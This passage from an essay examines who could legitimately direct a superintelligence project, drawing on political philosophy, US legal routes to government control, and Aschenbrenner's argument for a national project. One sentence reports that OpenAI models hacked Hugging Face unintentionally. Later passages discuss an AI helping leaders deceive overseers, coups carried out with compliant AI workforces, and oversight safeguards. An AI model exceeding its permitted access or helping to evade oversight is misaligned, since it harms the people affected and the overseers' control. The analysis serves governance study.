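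David Estlund's objection applies even if the experts are real experts and everything goes well. Estlund calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about surgery than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. If being right were enough to justify ruling, whoever held the true religion could rule everyone else, including people with sensible grounds for doubting it.

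Estlund's test is whether a claim to authority is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many that are mistaken. The engineers' claim would probably fail this test. Deciding how AI should treat a dissident or a disputed border is partly a moral matter, and skill at building AI is no evidence of good moral judgement. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund adds that a highly educated group may share some bias that nobody has yet thought to check for. People could reasonably worry about this even if they turned out to be wrong.

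In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. That suspicion has some merit, since a great deal depends on who counts as qualified. But Estlund does not think that numbers alone make anyone boss either. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepts that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. Majorities and experts both need a further justification, and the benevolent project has so far offered only its competence.

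### Constitutions and votes

John Rawls tried to find a justification of political power that people with very different beliefs could share. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as reasonable and rational", can endorse. This requirement applies to the basic framework, so citizens don't have to like every law, and a legitimate government may make some unjust ones.

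The engineers' model specification falls short of a Rawlsian constitution because it constrains the AI, not the people who can rewrite the specification. If the engineers published an excellent charter protecting free speech and equal access, and bound themselves to it, Rawls's principle would become much easier to satisfy. But Rawls had democracies in mind, and a reasonable citizen might still refuse to endorse any charter that gave the public no part in choosing or removing its rulers.

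Simmons objects that a constitution people *could* endorse is different from one they *did* endorse. If reasonable people would accept the charter, that shows it is a good charter, which is again justification rather than legitimacy. Rawls's defenders reply that legitimacy was always about justifying coercion, so justification is enough. On that view, the benevolent project could in principle become legitimate by governing itself well enough, without asking anyone. Anyone who doubts this probably thinks that people have to take some actual part in authorising power.

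In one democratic account, an authority is legitimate only if everyone under it can take part as an equal in its decisions. Estlund thinks fairness can't be the whole explanation, because tossing a coin between two policies is also fair but would be a terrible way to govern. In his view, votes and public debate must also be better than chance at finding good policies. He compares this to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to get the right answer.

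Philip Pettit's account of freedom fits the benevolent project almost exactly. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks you are free only if no one has the *capacity* to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The engineers might never abuse their power, but everyone would depend on them never wanting to. Pettit thinks people avoid domination only if they share equally in controlling those in power, so a population without that control would be unfree even if it were richer and well treated.

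The hardest problem for democratic accounts of legitimacy is that a vote cannot decide who should be allowed to vote in it. If Americans elected the project's engineers by a landslide, it would not be obvious why this gave the engineers authority over Kenyans. Some philosophers would give a vote to everyone a decision affects, which for a worldwide AI project might mean everyone alive.

### A standard for global institutions

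Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders and have no world electorate. Buchanan and Keohane thought global democracy was out of reach for now, but that the consent of states was too little on its own, because many states don't represent their people and weak ones may have no real option of refusing. Their standard therefore combines several conditions:

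- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- It must not persist in serious injustices, such as violations of the most basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that states could not get without it.
- Its conduct must roughly match its declared goals and procedures.
- It must release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge and contest what it does, including its goals.

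The benevolent project would meet the benefits condition and perhaps the injustice condition. It would fail the consent condition, and whether it met the information condition would depend on how much the engineers chose to publish.

This standard is more practical than the others for a consortium, but Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions with far less power. A country can leave the World Trade Organization, though it would lose a lot by leaving. If its hospitals, banks and army all ran on one project's AI, leaving might be nearly impossible, and its "continuing consent" would mean very little. A dictatorship's consent also couldn't stand in for the consent of the people it rules.

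### Five questions for any project

These philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from, but they find many of the same faults in the benevolent project. Five questions cover those faults, and anyone can ask them about any proposal without first deciding which theory is correct.

1. **Who authorised the principal?** This is Estlund's "what makes you boss?" Locke would look for the agreement of each person, democratic theorists for a decision in which people took part as equals, and Buchanan and Keohane for the consent of democratic states. Raz provides the least support for the question, since on his account good enough service can create authority without any of these.

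2. **What limits the principal?** Rawls requires a constitution that reasonable citizens can endorse, and Locke holds that no consent can license a breach of natural law. Raz supplies a narrower limit, because authority over one subject, such as dangerous biology, gives none over another.

3. **Who can call the principal to account?** Someone must be able to demand explanations, judge them and impose consequences. Pettit's equal control requires this directly. Buchanan and Keohane's condition about information makes it possible, and people need much the same information to tell whether an authority passes Raz's test.

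4. **What does the project owe outsiders?** Simmons's view that a right to rule holds only against particular people means that a project's own members cannot sign away everyone else's freedom. Buchanan and Keohane add a minimum of respect for human rights. Rawls's principle is less help here, because it is about what fellow citizens owe one another.

5. **How does the principal's authority end?** For Locke it ends when the ruler breaks the terms, and for Raz when obeying no longer helps. Buchanan and Keohane require consent to continue, which means that states must be able to withdraw it. On all three accounts authority can run out, so a project needs some way to give up power that does not depend on the principal's agreement.

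How much each answer counts depends on the theory. If the answer to the first question was "nobody", a strict follower of Locke would reject the authority on that basis alone. A follower of Raz might accept that answer in an emergency, but would then need very good answers to the third and fifth questions, because people must be able to check and replace an authority whose legitimacy rests on its performance.

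## How a government could take control of frontier AI

A government that took control of a single AI project would almost certainly claim legal authority to do so. The strength of that claim would depend on the country and on how the government took control. The United States is the most useful example because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. The table lists the US government's options, roughly from least to most forceful.

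| Route | Who decides | What Congress and the courts do | What control it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts or a voluntary merger | Agencies and company boards | Congress supplies money; courts may hear antitrust suits | Whatever the companies agree to |
| Conditions on purchasing | The department that buys | Courts step in if a company sues | Power to exclude a supplier, but not to command it |
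| Priority orders | The president or a delegated agency | Congress must keep the statute in force | First call on what a company sells |
| Allocation of chips | The president or a delegated agency | The same, and courts may test the president's reasons | A say over who has enough compute to train |
| Statutory monopoly | Congress and the president | Congress must pass a law, which courts can review | A ban on all rival training |
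| Nationalisation | Congress and the president | Congress must pass a law and pay; courts settle the price | Ownership of the companies' assets |

### Contracts and mergers

A government agency can hire a developer and use the contract to set who sees the model, how the company protects the weights and whose instructions the model follows. The government's main AI programmes rely on such agreements. Companies choose whether to take part in the Genesis Mission, for example, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order telling the Energy Department to build a research platform from its supercomputers and scientific data.

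The Super Intelligence Force involves even less compulsion. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president is fairly free to arrange officials into task forces, but a task force has no more power over a private company than its member agencies already had.

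Agreements can still give the government a lot of control. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a part of the profits. If the government took shares, its control would depend far more on whether they came with a veto over training runs than on how many it held.

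The companies could also merge into a national project, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024. Their boards and shareholders would have to agree. Antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and few mergers would do so more clearly than one between the leading AI developers. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, state attorneys general and injured competitors still could.

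The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, offers a partial way around this. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, but the section on voluntary agreements is permanent (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A voluntary agreement suits shared research better than a full merger.

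None of this binds a company that refuses to join. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how a US national project could bring in other developers, and this is hard if joining has to be voluntary. If Google stayed out, the government would have created a very large competitor to Google.

### Conditions on purchasing and the Anthropic case

The government is also a big customer, and it can threaten to stop buying. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its AI to unrestricted military use by that Friday or lose its contract. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk,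 or to use the DPA to gain wider use of its products over its objections.

Those two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the government needs it. Anthropic refused despite both. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that on the Friday night Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

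The courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The panel held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on which that designation rests, allowed Hegseth to blacklist the company immediately on urgent national security grounds. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

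The two rulings concern different designations under different statutes, so both can stand for now, though Anthropic says they conflict. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the panel relied on a dictionary at key points, although Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind differently.

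Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote, and the September ruling remains in force until it does.

A blacklisting gives the government no control over what a developer trains. Anthropic lost federal business but kept its model, its rules and its other customers. Under the September reasoning, though, a supplier's continuing influence over its model counts as a risk, and officials could hold that against any developer that wants a say in how the military uses its AI. Developers that need federal contracts would then have a strong reason to accept the government as principal. Anthropic similarly warned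 the court that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Priority orders

The Pentagon did not carry out its more forceful threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). Under Title I of the DPA, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress doesn't have to approve each use, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime.

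These powers may be about to lapse. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, they have been reauthorised at least 53 times since 1950 and lapsed in October and November 2025. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending act signed on 2 September extended them. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gives the new expiry as December. The date is probably 11 December, because the neighbouring extensions in the bill text run until then (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The government has continued to use the Act. In October it announced up to $150 million of DPA money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

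A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act may come with conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the law for five years but allow priority orders only in a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill passed committee 41–0 in April but had no Senate companion by August. Because the president declares national emergencies, the new condition would not be very hard to meet.

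It is uncertain how far a priority order would reach into an AI company. Phillips reports that experts warn nobody has tried these powers on frontier models. The government could probably make a developer serve it first with a model already on sale, but would have more trouble demanding one that isn't. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without restrictions was a product it didn't sell, and any developer could say the same of a model that only its own researchers use.

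The nearest precedent is a mild use of the Defense Production Act (DPA). In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of very large models report on their training and safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that this stretched a law about producing and prioritising tangible goods to cover the gathering of information. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court settled whether the DPA allowed it.

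### Allocating chips

To stop others from training frontier AI, the government would have to keep computing power from them, not just be first in the queue for it. The obvious tool is the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA). *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats computing capacity as something the Act could help the government secure, but suggests keeping allocation for emergencies. As Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, the government could use allocation to corner the chip supply for its own project, though this would be especially open to challenge without approval from Congress or the courts.

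The findings the president must make first are an obstacle. One is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, which advanced chips plausibly are. The other is that the government cannot meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Allocation exists to manage that kind of shortage, and a company's lawyers would surely point out that a president who wanted a monopoly would be using it to cause one. The president would have a better case if the project really needed nearly all the chips.

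The leading developers already own or rent enormous data centres, so the order would have to cover these as well as new chips. Directing the use of existing data centres looks much more like a seizure.

Export controls on chips have the opposite limitation. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can block sales of advanced chips abroad, and judges rarely interfere. That works against foreign developers but doesn't affect a data centre in Texas. Belfield suggests allowing companies to hold large concentrations of chips only if they follow domestic safety rules, so that a company that refused oversight could not assemble enough for a frontier training run. A full version in the United States would probably need a new law. Belfield intends it to enforce regulation on several developers, but an official who decides who may hold the chips could also approve only one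 applicant.

### What a president could do alone

The leading case on presidential seizures also concerns a vital industry in wartime. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies still owned the mills, and Sawyer told their presidents to keep managing them on behalf of the United States. In the terms used for AI projects, Truman had replaced the principal but kept the same owners and operators.

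The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, less than two months after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

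Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that presidential power varied with what Congress had done. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power, and a challenger must usually show that the whole federal government lacks that power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on how urgent the situation is. When a president defies the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

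Suppose a president signed an order saying that only a national project may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that several governments have used for extra scrutiny. The president's lawyers would cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) to show that Congress had authorised the order. Judges would probably be sceptical, because the Act deals with contracts and supplies and does not mention forbidding a whole line of research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of vast economic and political significance. If the same rule applies to presidents, the order would need clear authorisation too, because creating an AI monopoly would be such a decision.

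The government's fallback argument would be that Congress had been silent and the danger was urgent. This would be more convincing if a particular training run seemed about to cause a catastrophe than if the president wanted to win an AI race. The companies would reply that Congress has not been silent. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had thought too slow to use on the steel mills, and Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let it expire in 1953. A narrow power survives in the Selective Service law, under which the president may take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods meant only for the armed forces. That power might cover a military model, but it wouldn't cover models made for general use.

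So a court would probably strike down the order if someone challenged it. But a developer that depended on the government for contracts, electricity permits and export licences might decide not to sue. Two months is also a long time when AI is speeding up AI research. Truman could return the mills in much the same state, but a project that had copied a rival's weights would struggle to give up what it had learned from them. And the D.C. Circuit's September ruling shows that judges will sometimes defer a good deal to the government on national security once they find a statute to support their decision.

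Trump has taken a broad view of what existing law allows. In September, after industry leaders warned about the misuse of AI, he said the United States already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

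### What Congress could add

Some members of Congress evidently think the government lacks powers it needs. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

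Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal from inside the industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and give the government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written with the leading companies would protect those companies.

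Amodei's plan, like other forms of licensing, would leave several developers in place. But if officials could refuse any training run contrary to "the national interest", they could turn down every applicant but one and create a monopoly that Congress never voted for. They would struggle to favour one company if they could refuse only runs that failed a published safety test. A law clearly written for several developers would also make a president's order for a single project much weaker, because the order would contradict the statute.

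Congress could also create the monopoly openly, as it did for nuclear materials in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Courts would probably uphold a ban on private frontier training because Congress has broad power over interstate commerce. Developers might argue that publishing a model is protected speech, or that the ban had in effect taken their property. The property argument would be difficult to make for companies that could still sell their existing models. Congress would have to specify in the statute which organisation held the monopoly. The statute would also be the natural place to set out who directed that organisation and within what limits, but Congress would not be obliged to include this.

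Nationalisation would go further and transfer the companies themselves to the government. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which normally means what a willing buyer would have paid. That would be expensive, since investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. Confiscation without payment, as Ackerman proposes, would need a constitutional amendment. The government also could not easily lower the price by announcing a training ban first, because courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the same government plan as the taking.

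A government that paid to take over an AI developer would get the weights, the data centres and the legal rights to the software, but the researchers could resign. Their departure would be a serious loss today, but a smaller one if AI were already doing most of their work.

### Joining a consortium

A president who used a treaty would still need support in Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, although presidents often use agreements that pass both houses by simple majority instead. A president can make smaller agreements alone when existing law and budgets cover what the United States promises. The pilot project in Belfield's plan for an allied partnership might begin this way.

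A treaty setting up the consortium would not necessarily let the government close every American project outside it, because many treaties bind the United States towards other countries without changing the law for people inside the country. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not turn such a treaty into domestic law by order, and used Jackson's scheme to explain why. Unless the treaty clearly worked as domestic law, Congress would therefore have to pass much the same monopoly statute that a purely national project would need, and vote money for the American share. The other members would have to go through their own versions of this process.

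### How China directs its developers

The Chinese government needs far fewer new laws to take control. Developers of AI services for the public have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration since 2023, and many have to pass a security assessment. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies. State investors hold golden shares in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, usually stakes of about one per cent that come with a board seat. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support national intelligence work. Officials also guide companies informally, and in 2025 they reportedly told some of the largest to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

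A Chinese company that objected to state control would have no independent court to hear a case like *Youngstown*. Even so, Chinese leaders have let DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others compete. They may value the competition, or they may see no need to merge companies that already follow government instructions.

### Lawful and still unauthorised

Suppose a president takes the risk of using the Defense Production Act (DPA) and makes the required findings. The Energy Department then allocates almost all of the country's AI compute to its own project. Two companies sue, but an appeals court defers to the president on national security, and the Supreme Court declines to hear the case. The project is then lawful, with the president as its principal.

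If a president used the Defense Production Act to take control of the only project allowed to build superintelligence, Congress would in a sense have authorised it. Congress gave presidents the power to allocate materials in 1950 and has renewed it more than fifty times. The stopgap act that included the most recent extension passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). But those members were voting to keep the government open until December, and it would be odd to say they had chosen who should direct such a project. Every official involved could act under a valid law without anyone with the standing to decide that question having decided it.

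The limits on the principal would be just as weak. The DPA regulates what the president may do with the chips, but not who may rewrite the model specification, which citizens get access, or whether the AI should obey an order that the staff working on it believe is illegal. The Constitution and criminal law would still apply to the people giving the orders, but a court can enforce them only if someone finds out what the orders were.

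A statute written for the purpose could fix the first fault and leave the second. Congress might debate for months and then pass a single sentence giving a national project the exclusive right to train frontier models under the president's direction. Americans would then know who had authorised the principal, but still not what the principal was forbidden to do.

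## The argument that elected governments already have the authority

A president who took over frontier AI could argue that voters had already given the government that authority. They elected it to defend the country, and if superintelligence is a weapon, commanding it is part of that job. Sam Altman made a similar point in March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he believes a democratically elected government should prevail over "unelected private companies". Ackerman, who wants the companies nationalised, also starts from the idea that AI is a weapon, so the argument has some appeal on the left too.

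Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who forecast a merger of the leading laboratories, wrote the best-known version of this argument. It appeared in June 2024 as *The Project*, part IV of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the coming of superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner doesn't set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military power.
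2. Democracies put that kind of power under an elected government, not under private individuals.
3. The institutions that restrain the US government have lasted for more than two centuries.
4. The arrangements that AI companies made to restrain themselves failed when first tested.
5. So the US government should command superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence would then have the equivalent of a private nuclear arsenal, and could plausibly overthrow the government. Hardly anyone would accept private control of nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner saw no reason to accept it for AI.

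Aschenbrenner calls his appeal to institutions "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions more than newly designed ones. The US military has long had the weapons to seize power, but in Aschenbrenner's view, courts, laws, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so. He says the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week.

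This comparison is a little unfair, because American institutions did badly at first too. The country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, lasted eight years. The country was fighting a civil war 72 years after its current constitution took effect. The institutions became reliable partly because people repaired them after they failed, and a superintelligence project might not leave time for repairs.

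Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, which would work much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin. He didn't expect the army to employ the researchers, and companies would still run the project, but on the government's behalf. He admitted that this would give companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

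### A prediction and a justification

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that the government will take charge, whether or not it should. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had very mixed feelings about whether a government project would be good. A correct prediction wouldn't make the project legitimate, just as correctly predicting a coup wouldn't give anyone a duty to obey the generals. But Aschenbrenner also says that a chief executive should not have sole command of superintelligence and that the country needs a "sane chain of command". This moral argument could be right even if the prediction is wrong.

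The prediction still has time to come true. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be running by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. As of December 2026, the government has mostly talked about consulting the companies and owning part of them. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, which seems quite unlike the secure research project Aschenbrenner predicted.

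Trump has also been fairly open to public stakes. In June he spoke of making OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By October, when asked about such stakes, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). But David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checks Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. For example, he expected security to tighten, but export controls have loosened.

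Part of the explanation may be who owns the technology. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that AI's leading researchers, intellectual property and money are in the private sector, unlike those of the Manhattan Project. A column in the South China Morning Post says of the Genesis Mission that the American state has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Most technologies that armies depend on, such as electricity, steel and jet engines, also stayed largely in private hands. Governments bought them and kept secret only the last steps that turned them into weapons. Nuclear weapons were an exception, and AI will be another only if a trained model is nearly a weapon by itself.

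Governments can also change course quickly. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars within weeks. Patel recalls asking AI policy people in Washington about nationalisation and being told how difficult it would be. When he asked whether that would still be true of superintelligence, they replied, "yeah I guess that would be nationalized."

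### A chain of command with open questions

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work. It draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would be above all a national security technology, and that private laboratories are far too easy to spy on. But they don't share his confidence in existing institutions, and write that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence".

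Their reason is that superintelligence could let one person do what used to take many. Someone at a computer might launch a crippling cyberattack or an automated persuasion campaign without anyone else approving or even knowing about it. A political appointee with a four-year post could end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody intended that when making the appointment. The AI might also help the appointee deceive or persuade the officials meant to supervise the project.

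Harris and Harris make several definite proposals:

- The project should have checks from the very beginning that stop its leaders from using the AI for personal or ideological ends.
- Someone must be able to halt development after a serious security breach, if controlling superintelligence looks too difficult, or if oversight itself is about to fail.
- The overseers should talk directly and constantly to the technical researchers, because some laboratories now use their policy staff to filter what officials hear.
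- Researchers should have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
- The project should keep a record of who has handled its digital material. Once an AI is persuasive enough, no member of staff should be able to query it alone.
- The United States should publicly commit to democratic oversight, partly because China could not credibly do the same, and share the benefits with its allies.

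Harris and Harris leave much of the rest as questions. How many people must independently approve a major decision, and which decisions are major? Who checks that the people in the chain of command aren't under duress or foreign influence? How can the project remove a compromised leader without creating a removal procedure that someone else could compromise? They say the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, as the military does, but ask how to achieve this. They don't choose between the president and Congress, who might give opposite orders.

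These proposals are useful and more specific than anything in Aschenbrenner's essay, but they make his argument harder to defend. If the government has to invent new checks before it can safely command superintelligence, the long record of the existing checks is not enough to give it the right to do so.

### People who can refuse

Most of the institutions on Aschenbrenner's list depend on people who can say no. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals showed the country that something was badly wrong. Nixon left office less than ten months later.

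Aschenbrenner writes that the US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country. But a great many of its roughly 1.3 million active-duty members would have to take part, and a loyal AI workforce would remove that obstacle. Aschenbrenner himself writes in a footnote that a chief executive attempting a coup wouldn't need the employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of the director of a government project. So the automation that makes private command of superintelligence so dangerous also weakens the institutions he wants to rely on instead.

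His reply, in the interview with Patel, is to train the AI to follow the Constitution, so that it would refuse unlawful orders as generals do. But the principal would still control the training.

People refuse less often than one might think. According to an essay in Common Dreams, the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to restrict the use of the bomb, but it went through official channels and almost certainly didn't reach him before Hiroshima. Even so, refusals probably matter more than their number suggests, because leaders don't usually give orders they expect subordinates to disobey.

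Altman favours deference to elected governments but wants to keep some ability to refuse them. Semafor reports that he promised not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

### What Congress and the courts would know

Legislators and judges can restrain a project only if they know about it. In 1943 a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman was investigating waste in war contracts and began to ask about a huge plant at Hanford, Washington, which was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to drop the matter, and he agreed. Truman got a full account of the project only after he became president, a few months before he had to decide how to use the bomb.

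In another footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a future project probably shouldn't repeat this history, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. That would give Congress some say over who runs the project, but senators wouldn't necessarily know what those officials did afterwards, when the AI might be changing every few weeks. Congress now has intelligence committees that can examine secret programmes, so its members would know more than they did in 1943, but most of them would still be approving trillions of dollars on trust.

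Courts can act only when someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance without individual warrants. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers couldn't show that the government was monitoring them or was about to. If a secret project told its AI to be slightly less helpful to the president's critics, those critics would have even more trouble proving it.

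Secrecy also causes problems inside a project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, argues that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation. Another, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and the project's secrecy seems to have been more effective at keeping information from Congress than from Stalin.

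Every democracy keeps some military secrets and remains a democracy, as a defender could point out. But those secrets usually concern a small part of what the government does. A single project might have to keep secret the workings of a technology that the public used for almost everything.

### What voters have authorised

Voters elect governments partly to deal with things that nobody expected, which weakens the objection that nobody campaigned for a superintelligence monopoly in 2024. The Republican platform that year included nearly the opposite, a promise to repeal President Biden's order on AI because the party thought it held back innovation. But the voters of 2000 didn't choose a response to the attacks of September 2001 either, and few people think the government therefore had no right to respond.

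A more serious objection is that the authority to defend a country doesn't include the authority to remake it. Justice Jackson made a version of this point in the steel seizure case, writing that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the army and navy, but not of the country, its industries and its inhabitants. A president could reasonably claim that the power to defend the country covers using AI to stop missiles or find spies, but it would be much harder to claim that it covers deciding what the AI tells schoolchildren about history or which businesses get the newest model.

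Aschenbrenner expects the government to permanently keep only the military uses. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop the civilian uses, as Boeing used technology from its bombers to build the 707 airliner. Patel objects that nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, whereas the civilian uses of superintelligence would be available almost immediately. A government that had robot factories and fusion reactors would need very little from anyone outside the project, so it would have little reason to trade with them. Aschenbrenner replies that economic distribution is "a whole other issue" and will be rough. He sets no date for the handover and doesn't say who would decide that the danger was over.

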